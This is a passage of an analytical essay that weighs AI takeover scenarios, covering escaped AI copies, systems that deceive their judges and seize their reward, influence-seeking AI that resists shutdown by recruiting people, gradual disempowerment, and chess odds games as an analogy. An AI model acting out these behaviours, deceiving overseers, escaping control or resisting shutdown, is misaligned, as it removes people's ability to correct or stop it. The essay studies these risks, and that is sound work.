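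### Fast without a sudden jump

Christiano was once best known in this debate for arguing against Bostrom's picture. His 2018 essay predicted a more continuous takeoff. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is still extremely useful, so the world will already be changing quickly when the stronger system arrives. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel recalls that the essay seemed to make many people in his community more sceptical of the classic arguments for AI risk.

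Continuous progress can still be fast. Christiano cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to around 40% in the year to November 2026. A series of ordinary releases can produce a rise like that without any single astonishing model, and the plans of a government that had relied on the 2% figure would be badly out of date a year later.

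He also said that AI had achieved more in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. According to BetaKit, he called this an alarming warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. Researchers can often check a proof without much computation, whereas testing a new way to train AI may take weeks on thousands of chips.

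A takeover may not need AI that is more intelligent than people. In the essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If those copies worked together against humanity, they would be like a large, highly skilled country that nobody had known existed. He thought they could win through numbers and coordination alone.

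Ajeya Cotra described a related scenario in 2022. A company trains an AI called Alex on many kinds of computer work and rewards it when human judges like the result. Alex learns that honesty usually pleases the judges but that deceiving them sometimes pleases them more. The company then uses huge numbers of copies of Alex for research, and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Eventually the copies can get more reward by seizing control of the reward system than by pleasing people. Power shifts suddenly in this scenario, even though no single improvement in Alex was sudden.

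The argument about jumps therefore matters more for how much warning people get than for the outcome.

### Could people just switch it off?

AI systems run on computers that need electricity, and people control the power supply. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, switching off Agent-4 saves humanity. This works because Agent-4 still runs only on its company's machines and the people in charge have decided to stop it.

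The accounts of takeover mostly describe how those two conditions might fail. Sable's owners could turn off every machine in their building without affecting the escaped copy. Agent-5 does not need to escape, because the officials who could shut it down have come to depend on it and trust its advice. An AI system that ran hospitals, banks and power stations would be even harder to switch off, because doing so would hurt people immediately, while people would still disagree about the danger of leaving it on.

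Christiano expects confusion to make this worse. An AI system could recruit people to its side or set those with conflicting goals against each other. Gibbs reports him as saying that if a government then tried to shut it down, a person on the street might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or technology companies were abusing it. Some people would resist the shutdown for decent reasons.

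Competition adds another difficulty, because if a company stopped work on a dangerous model, someone could steal it and carry on. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano says that both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently had quite unsophisticated intruders in their systems. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months.

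Emergency measures against an AI system that had already spread look unattractive. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND examined some of them, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Either would do enormous damage to the people it was meant to protect, and might not reach every copy of the system.

The objection is strong early on and weakens as AI systems spread and people come to depend on them. It doesn't defeat the scenarios, but it shows that they are most fragile in the early period. A scenario in which the takeover succeeds needs a reason why nobody acted while a few people could still have ended it by closing one data centre.

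### The physical world takes time

A plan that takes seconds to think of may take years to carry out, because someone has to build the factories and robots, and biology experiments take as long as cells take to grow. Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon looked at these limits in RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

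They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. Nuclear war seemed very unlikely to kill everyone, even if an AI system started one. An engineered disease was a more plausible threat, but some communities are isolated and others would isolate themselves. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and an AI system would have to find them to cause extinction. Heating the planet beyond what people could survive might be possible in principle, but would take industry on a vast scale.

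To cause human extinction, an AI system would have to intend it, control important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep itself running after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that this would be immensely difficult, though they couldn't rule it out. They also found that such threats would usually develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

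This is a serious problem for any story in which everyone dies within days, and a smaller one for the accounts compared above. Agent-5 spends more than two years on the physical work, with permission, and people help because the robots make them rich. Sable hires people, and later gets factories because a disaster has made them necessary. In both cases people can see the factories going up but don't know what they are for, so the long preparation gives them no useful warning.

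The RAND study is also about extinction, and an AI system could control the world's governments without finding the last survivors on a remote island. An AI system that still needed humans to maintain it might even keep people alive. The study therefore gives better reasons to doubt a quick extinction than a quick loss of control.

Yudkowsky would add that analysts can only consider weapons and methods they already know about. That may be true, but nobody can check a method that nobody can describe, and a scenario that depends on such a method breaks the rule that each step should follow from the last.

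### Why a vivid story seems likelier than it is

Details make a story more convincing, but they also make it less probable. Suppose that a takeover requires five steps and that each percentage below is the chance of a step if all the earlier ones have happened:

- An AI system develops aims that conflict with those of its makers (70%).
- Its makers fail to notice (60%).
- A copy escapes their control (60%).
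- The copy finds money and helpers (80%).
- Nobody manages to stop it (50%).

Each step has a probability of at least 50%, but the probability of the whole chain is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 10%. If the author adds that the money comes from stolen cryptocurrency, which would be true in three cases out of ten, the probability falls to 3%. The added detail probably still makes the story easier to believe, because readers no longer have to wonder where the money came from.

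Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference to estimate probabilities for the following year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, even though two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

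Readers of takeover scenarios can make the same error, and so can their writers, who have spent months making every step feel natural. One reply is that a takeover could happen in other ways, so it is more probable than any single scenario.

Another reply concerns how the steps are related. Suppose that each of five steps has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all of them happen is about 3%. Now suppose that everything depends on how capable the AI system is, and that there is an even chance of two cases. If the system is very capable, each step has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Any single step still has a 50% chance overall. But the chance that all five happen is

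0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

or 30%, about ten times as high. The chance that all five fail rises by just as much. People who multiply the steps of a scenario as if they were separate coin tosses can therefore underestimate it badly, while people who are carried along by the story can overestimate it.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that if an outcome is likely, it shouldn't be hard to come up with concrete examples of how it might happen. If the only takeover story anyone could write depended on a string of miracles, that would be a reason to doubt that a takeover is likely. The three accounts here pass this test reasonably well, since they begin in different ways and reach a takeover by different means. They aren't fully independent, though, because the people who wrote them have read and argued with one another for years.

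A coherent scenario can answer someone who claims that an AI takeover is impossible. It is less useful against the critic Gary Marcus. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he accepts that AI could increase serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term. Marcus can accept that a scenario is coherent and still find it too improbable to be credible, so another scenario won't settle the matter.

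In 1978 the retired British general John Hackett and a group of military and political advisers published *The Third World War*, a detailed account of a Soviet attack on Western Europe in August 1985. They knew the armies, the weapons and the politics, and each step in their account followed sensibly from the last. No war came that August, but this doesn't prove that Hackett had made a mistake, because a war with a 10% chance usually wouldn't happen. Nobody could tell from the book, though, whether the chance was 10%, 1% or less.

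## Expert scenarios of a gradual loss of influence

The scenarios of a sudden takeover all involve an AI system that hides a goal its makers did not intend. Other researchers think people could lose influence without such a system. In their accounts, companies, governments and ordinary users hand work over to AI for sensible reasons, and years later their own wishes have little effect on what happens.

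Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave this idea its usual name in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think steady progress in AI could permanently disempower humanity, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do or an AI system that is obviously out of control. They would count that as an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects.

### Why institutions serve people

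Their argument starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because of law and goodwill, and partly because they need them. A company that treats its staff badly may lose them. A government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices, fight its wars and, in a democracy, vote for it. A song or a political movement survives only if people give it their attention and pass it on.

If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, institutions depend on people less. Workers can still strike and citizens can still refuse to enlist, but this does less damage to their employer or government. Those in charge then have less reason to respect people's rights, even if no rights are repealed. Elections might continue, but AI could shape what voters believe and carry out much of the work of government afterwards.

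Changes in the economy, the state and culture then reinforce one another. Companies that own AI systems become the main source of tax revenue, which gives them more influence over the law. Officials who rely on AI write rules that encourage wider use of it. AI also produces much of what people read and watch, so handing decisions to AI may come to seem normal. The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which is otherwise critical, praises the argument about culture. Until now, a way of life that left people unable to work could not spread far, because the society that adopted it would have collapsed. If human work no longer mattered, that limit would disappear.

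Oil states offer a rough comparison, since a government that lives on oil money doesn't need much tax from its citizens. Some of these states give their people little say, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A government can stay responsive after its citizens lose one source of leverage, though Norway still needs its people for almost everything except the oil revenue.

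### From one insurer to a whole country

A made-up example shows how a single company's choice could grow into a national problem. An insurer employs 1,000 people to handle claims. It finds that AI can do most of the work for much less, so it keeps 100 of the employees and cuts its prices. Its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Banks, law firms and shops make the same choice, as quickly as the usual limits on the spread of technology allow.

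In a hypothetical country, the government collects half its revenue from taxes on wages. Over twenty years, that share falls to a tenth, and most of the rest comes to be paid by a few companies that run AI systems. At the start, a month-long general strike would put about 4% of the year's revenue at risk (half of one twelfth). Twenty years later, the same strike would put less than 1% at risk, and most production would continue.

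Voters then elect a party that promised to limit AI in offices. The finance ministry, which uses AI to prepare its forecasts, warns that under such limits the companies would move abroad and the government could no longer pay pensions. The forecast is honest and correct, and the party drops its promise.

Everyone has acted reasonably, and no AI system has deceived anyone. In the first year the insurer could have rehired its staff. Once its rivals had cut their prices, it could no longer do so alone, and by the end even parliament would find it very expensive to reverse the change. Christiano described a more extreme version of this problem on the podcast AXRP (2021). If people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, he argued, they would have no other way of getting it done, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system that didn't want to go back.

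The example depends on some doubtful assumptions. The claims handlers might find other jobs that the country needed, as many workers did after earlier waves of automation. Parliament could also tax the companies differently, buy shares in them or agree on common rules with other countries.

### Getting what you can measure

Christiano had set out much of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He started from the fact that trial and error works much better for goals people can measure quickly. For instance, a police force can count reported crimes, but people want less actual crime. AI systems could try a huge number of ways to lower the reported figure, including suppressing complaints or hiding police failures.

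Christiano expected that people would notice some of these problems, and that choosing better measures and forbidding the worst tricks would work for a while. As the systems became more complicated, though, people would also need AI to design the corrections, and would have to judge those by yet another measure. In this ending, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", investors might own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded.

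He also described a scenario he called "going out with a bang", in which training might produce AI systems that seek influence. These systems would score well because pleasing their trainers is a good way to gain influence. For years they would be useful and look harmless. Eventually society would depend on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from a catastrophe than from cooperating. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could trigger that catastrophe.

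The bang is therefore a kind of AI takeover that a long handover makes possible. It might involve no visible destruction. In one version, military leaders give an order and discover that nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but the response has to go through the same automated institutions. A commenter on the post complained that readers thought these scenarios contained no robot armies, pointing out that any effective army would by then consist of robots.

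### A slow cause and a sudden end

Society could also collapse suddenly without any AI system seeking influence. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes *decisive* risk from *accumulative* risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

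Suppose that a country's money, trust and working institutions give it 100 points of resilience, and that problems with AI reduce this by four points a year. The country recovers fully from any shock smaller than its remaining resilience. Every five years it suffers a 50-point shock, perhaps a severe recession. It recovers from the first shock, when it has 80 points left, and from the second, when it has 60, but it collapses at the third because it has only 40.

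The third shock was no bigger than the first two, and anyone who had watched the country recover twice would have had good reason to expect another recovery. After a 15-year decline, however, the country might collapse within days. It had become vulnerable after twelve and a half years, when its resilience fell below 50 points. Had people known this, they could still have saved it during the next two and a half years by rebuilding what it had lost.

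Kasirzadeh sets her own scenario in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos and disinformation have destroyed much of the public's trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause a financial crash and riots. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust one another or official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

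Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest" shock could bring down a fragile society. But the scenario's simultaneous attacks on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The scenario is more convincing as an explanation of why the response to the attacks fails.

She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without wiping out humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections helped researchers develop vaccines within a year. Her scenario explains how a collapse might spread better than it explains why the survivors could never rebuild.

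Kasirzadeh's scenario also ends with almost nothing working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear an ending in which the economy may be booming and the government may work very efficiently, but no longer for the people it governs. Neither account estimates how fast influence or resilience would decline. Kasirzadeh left the time axis of her diagram without units because she considered the timing uncertain. Other researchers, however, have written equations for a contest between AI workforces.

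### Surprise without a hidden plan

Gradual disempowerment could take people by surprise even if they had no opponent and every step was public, because no single event would prompt them to stop.

Christiano doubted that most people would ever agree that things had gone wrong. For a while people would in fact be getting richer, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. He also noted that if engineers do good safety work and promptly fix every small failure, there may never be a medium-sized one that frightens people into making bigger changes.

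People may feel they are gaining influence while they are losing it. A person who types one sentence and gets back a finished research report can do more than before, but AI has made nearly all the choices in the report.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) look for a precedent in social media. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, they point out that every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows someone a very narrow range of views. One study they cite found that people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later.

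Li and colleagues worry that AI assistants could have similar effects. Someone might keep asking an assistant whether an argument with a friend proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer could be kind and reasonable, yet together they could make it harder for the person to consider any other explanation. An assistant might influence people more than a feed does, because it can write a new reply to each objection and may remember earlier conversations. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test.

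They give several reasons why such harm is hard to see. It has no dramatic moment to attract attention. Its cause is often unclear, since someone who becomes isolated while using an assistant may be using it because they were already lonely. Measuring it takes much longer than checking a single answer, and researchers have to decide which changes in a person count as harm.

The paper contains no new data and is mainly about people's beliefs and habits rather than who controls society. The evidence from social media is also mixed. In a study of teenagers the paper cites, some felt better when they used social media more, some felt worse, and others felt little or no difference. The comparison is therefore a good reason to think people could overlook a slow loss of influence, but much weaker evidence that one will happen.

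People did eventually react to social media. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from the main platforms, more than 20 years after Facebook launched.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out reactions that would counter it, such as workers organising after they lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as job losses that increase the power of AI companies. Jedlička finds that these accounts don't explain well why a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

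Jedlička cites several cases of workers resisting technology that threatened their jobs. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines, and in the 1830s farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička thinks that today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were, because many of them are highly skilled professionals.

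Countries would also react differently. The European Union might soften the effects of job losses through its welfare systems and employment law, while the Chinese Communist Party could control how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore expects several futures instead of one worldwide decline.

He uses the term *social singularity* for the point when people's expectations of superhuman AI change society enough to redirect AI development, perhaps before superhuman AI exists. A widely believed prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

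This is a good criticism of any account in which people merely watch, but people who resist may still fail. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. In his post, Christiano also gave reasons why resistance might fail. He expected popular reform movements to arise without knowing what to change, and thought countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces with AI would contain a revolution. None of them shows that resistance would fail in every country.

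The labour movements that won shorter hours could threaten to stop work that nobody else could do. If AI can do that work, workers lose this threat, and resistance probably has its best chance early, when the harm is still hard to see.

Resistance also makes the pace harder to predict. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time until a revolution broke out, seemingly from nowhere. He adds that a government that suppressed such a revolt might delay change for decades or fix the country's course permanently.

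### Would a hostile AI wait that long?

Some people who do expect an AI takeover think a gradual one is unlikely for another reason. They argue that an AI system with its own goals could act much faster than any government, and that much of the public already distrusts AI. Openly taking a little more power each year would give people time to respond, so the system would do better to behave perfectly until it could win in a single strike.

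That argument is convincing for an AI system that is plotting, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require a plot. The two dangers could also combine, since a hidden AI system could strike more easily if people had already automated their armies and banks.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* concludes that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, or end with a few people holding power. Its author worries much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power. Other critics add that handing decisions to AI is harmless if its owners still decide how to spend the profits. Anyone with a trustworthy AI adviser could also ask it whether they were losing influence and what to do about it.

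Proponents of the gradual account reply that engineers can't make an AI system trustworthy once and then stop checking. A system might do everything its users want for years but work against their interests over a much longer period. And an honest AI adviser might say the government needs drastic reform, which no single user could bring about.

If a few owners kept control, humanity as a whole would not be disempowered in the strict sense, but almost everyone else would still have lost their influence.

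Some critics trust the law to protect people. Every individual is already very weak compared with the rest of society, yet the law lets most people keep their property. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that the institutions that enforce the law would gradually lose their reasons to protect people.

### How it would differ from ordinary automation

People have automated work for centuries without losing control of their societies, so the number of tasks that AI performs is a poor measure of disempowerment. Researchers may find better signs of it in the arguments on both sides.

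| Observation | Ordinary automation | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose their jobs | Most find other work that employers need | People lose bargaining power in nearly every occupation |
| Government revenue | Much of it still comes from ordinary people's earnings | Most of it comes from a few owners of AI |
| Elections | New governments can change policies on AI | Governments change, but policies on AI hardly do |
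| Taking a task back | Expensive, but people still know how | Nobody can do the work, or stopping would cause a crisis |
| Recovery from similar shocks | About as fast as before | Slower each time |

Taking a task back from AI is the most direct test, because an organisation can't be sure it could manage without AI until it tries. A hospital could run one ward without AI for a day, and a finance ministry could prepare one budget without it. If either failed, it would still have time to train more staff. The military leaders in Christiano's story discover during an emergency that they can't manage without AI.

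None of the other observations would prove much alone. A government may rely less on taxes on wages because it has found oil, and a country may recover slowly from a recession because its population is ageing. Such alternative explanations would be less plausible if several of these changes happened together, and most strongly in the countries that used the most AI. If those countries stayed as responsive to their voters as before, that would be evidence against Kulveit's argument.

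## Why a stronger problem-solver is hard to predict

A takeover story can contain only moves that its writer has thought of, and an AI system much better at solving problems than the writer might do something else. People who expect such a system to win therefore often decline to say how. Chess players can likewise expect to lose to a much stronger opponent without being able to predict the winning moves, so declining to say how need not be an excuse.

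### Knowing the winner but not the moves

Chess organisations give players ratings that rise and fall with their results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, the chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3700, while the human record is 2882. With that gap, even the record holder could expect less than one point from 100 games.

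In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they would have to be at least as good at chess as the engine Stockfish to predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it will beat them.

Yudkowsky had worked through the puzzle years earlier in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagined the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only his prediction of who will win.

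The article *Vingean uncertainty* is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't extrapolate a story beyond the creation of minds greater than his own. In its example, you are playing Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, and before each of Deep Blue's turns you give a probability for every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

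Yudkowsky argued in *Expected Creative Surprises* that a surprising move from a stronger opponent should make you more confident of losing. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably calculated something you missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

His everyday example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive even though he can't predict a single turn. To predict the arrival, he has to know that his friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

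When applied to AI, the argument is weakest on these conditions. A chess program has a known goal, winning, but researchers disagree about what goals a very capable AI system would have, or whether it would pursue any goal consistently. Competence is also harder to establish. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* commented that people can predict Kasparov's victory because he has a track record of beating ordinary masters. Chess ratings also depend on past games, and no AI system has a record of taking control of a country. The chess argument explains how someone could be sure of the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, but the confidence has to come from other evidence.

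### A proof that exact prediction is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the point about moves into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
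4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition must be false.

Step 2 leaves out people who get help from a machine. Someone running a second copy of Stockfish on the same hardware with the same settings could often predict the first copy's moves without getting better at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore adds "without machine aid" when it makes the same argument about Deep Blue. Researchers could similarly test a copy of an AI system to see what it does, although the copy might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

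Step 3 fails in simple situations. A child who has learned perfect tic-tac-toe strategy plays the game as well as any superintelligence could, without being a superintelligence. Even in chess, an amateur can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen.

The proof therefore shows at most that no unaided person could predict every decision. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people could still do better than random guessing. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on processes that nobody can predict in detail without running them step by step. Some of these processes still behave predictably on a large scale. Similarly, an engineer can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder without tracking any of the molecules.

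Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This follows only if safety requires people to know exactly what a system will do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. The novice is safe because the program's options are limited.

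People know those limits better in some fields than in others. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, however intelligent the person or machine attempting it. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people have often found surprising ways to manipulate one another. There is therefore a stronger case that an AI system would find an unknown way to persuade its guards than that it would find a way to break the laws of chemistry.

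A system can be unpredictable without being more intelligent than people, because it may search among options that people find hard to think about. Unpredictable behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system could win a contest against people.

### What an extra queen is worth

An ordinary chess game starts with equal forces, but an AI system that tried to take over would begin with far fewer resources than humanity. Chess players traditionally test such mismatches with games "at odds", in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

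Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's chances against a superintelligence to an amateur's against a grandmaster. The blogger titotal tested the comparison in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing the chess engine Stockfish with various handicaps. He estimated his rating at about 1100, which would give him roughly one chance in a million of winning an equal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten. When it started without two bishops, it won about half the games. When it started without a rook, he lost about 20 games before he drew one, and played another 30 or so before he won.

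He tried to avoid big mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. At queen odds he started with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once both sides had lost all their knights and bishops, he had 27 points against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with.

An older forum post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, reached a similar conclusion by calculation. It estimated that AlphaZero, another superhuman program, would drop from a rating of about 3500 to 1500 if it lost its queen, so a grandmaster should beat it reliably. The post's author took this as proof that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

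But Stockfish is a poor choice for this test, because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. A player who picks each option a third of the time can't be exploited, but will win only a third of the rounds against someone who always plays rock, while a player who notices the habit will win every round with paper.

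Volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project have done the equivalent in chess. They trained versions of their program, Leela, to play odds games, in which the stronger player starts with a handicap, against imitations of human players. These versions make moves that would be bad against a perfect opponent but lead people into mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that in odds games, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, even if it means giving away another pawn or two.

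The results were far better than Stockfish's. The table draws on *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), all by Leela Chess Zero. The games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, come from Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers.

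| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Leela won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | A few minutes | Leela won 14–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
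| A queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | About a minute | Match drawn |

The rating formula can also estimate a rating from results. In Jerusalem, Leela started every game without a rook and scored 22 points from 31 games, or 0.71 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 155 rating points over its opponents. Their average rating was 2166, so Leela's estimated rating with this handicap was 2321, roughly that of a strong master.

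The human players did much better with more time. In fast games at the same odds against some of the world's top 50, Leela's performance rating was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) shows the same pattern for Awonder Liang, who played Leela at knight odds. He lost six and drew four of his ten fastest games, but lost none of the four slower ones. Even with plenty of time, people had to play extremely well to win. Nobody in Jerusalem won a game with an accuracy score below 97%. This score measures how closely a player's moves match a chess engine's choices.

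These figures probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning get bored and stop, while people who keep losing play on. A player with a large enough material advantage can also still beat Leela. One reader, who had played about 15 ordinary games in his life, won on about his tenth attempt when Leela started without its knights and bishops. He traded pieces until Leela had only a few possible moves, then checked that he was safe against each one.

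Resources can therefore offset skill, and a player can make a stronger opponent more predictable by reducing its options. But experts were bad at judging how much of an advantage would be enough. Kaufman reports that Nakamura was surprised to lose the match at rook odds, especially by such a score. Someone who had relied on the calculation about AlphaZero would have been even more surprised.

### More moves than chess

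Titotal accepts that his experiment reveals very little about how large an advantage people would need over a real AI system. In the real world, secrets, new inventions and people who change sides all help the more intelligent party. But an AI system discovered early might face all the world's armies while it still depended on people for electricity.

When he posted the experiment on the forum LessWrong as *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, several readers thought chess understated the danger. Intelligence is of little use in tic-tac-toe once both players know the game, because only 255,168 different games are possible. Chess exceeds that number by White's third move. The real world offers far more possible actions than chess, and people have explored only a tiny fraction of them. If the benefit of intelligence grows with the number of options, a small lead over humanity might be decisive.

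Speed would also matter more outside chess. Chess players take turns, so Leela has to wait for its opponent however quickly it picks a move. Outside chess, a fast AI system could act a thousand times before anyone responded.

One reader replied that the world is also chaotic. A brilliant person can't predict the weather on a given day next year any better than an average meteorologist, because tiny unknown differences have large effects. Being cleverer may help over thousands of decisions but make little difference to a single contest, such as one struggle for control of the world. Long plans would be affected most, since an AI system would have to keep correcting them, and each correction would give people another chance to notice.

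People can also change the rules, which chess players cannot do. One commenter cited Nazi Germany's plan to wreck the British economy with forged banknotes, and argued that a less squeamish enemy might have succeeded. Another answered that the government could have issued new notes and used bank records to reverse the damage. In 1943 the Bank of England did stop issuing its larger notes.

The many unexplored moves are a good reason to expect surprises, but a weaker reason to expect human defeat. An AI system would gain most where it could act quickly, try again after a failure and get results that nobody could reverse.

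Several readers raised a more basic objection to the odds games. They argued that someone clever with few resources wouldn't agree to an open fight. Such a person would look for allies, gather resources quietly and avoid appearing to be an opponent.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Armed forces have surprised equally intelligent enemies in this way. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the best-known case in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet in Hawaii, even though American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year.

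In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. The meaning of this message seemed obvious after the attack, but at the time it was one of a great many, and Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in other ports. Wohlstetter called the useful pieces of evidence *signals* and the irrelevant or misleading ones *noise*. She argued that the Americans had plenty of signals but couldn't pick them out until they knew what had happened.

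Even a direct warning didn't help. On 27 November Washington told its Pacific commanders to expect war, but the navy's message named targets in Southeast Asia. The army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage by parking his aircraft close together, which made them easier for sentries to watch but also easier to destroy from the air.

The attack on Pearl Harbor also included a small unforeseen strategy. Torpedoes dropped from aircraft normally sank too deep for such a shallow harbour, and many American officers thought this protected the ships. But Japanese engineers had added wooden fins that kept the torpedoes nearer the surface.

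In *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that most victims of sudden attacks had received some warning, and that the failure often lay in the response. Leaders may disbelieve a warning, wait for better evidence or worry that preparing for war will provoke one. False alarms make them more reluctant to act. Israel called up reservists at great expense in the spring of 1973, and no attack came. When Egypt and Syria gathered their forces again before attacking on 6 October, Israeli intelligence chiefs still thought that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had better aircraft.

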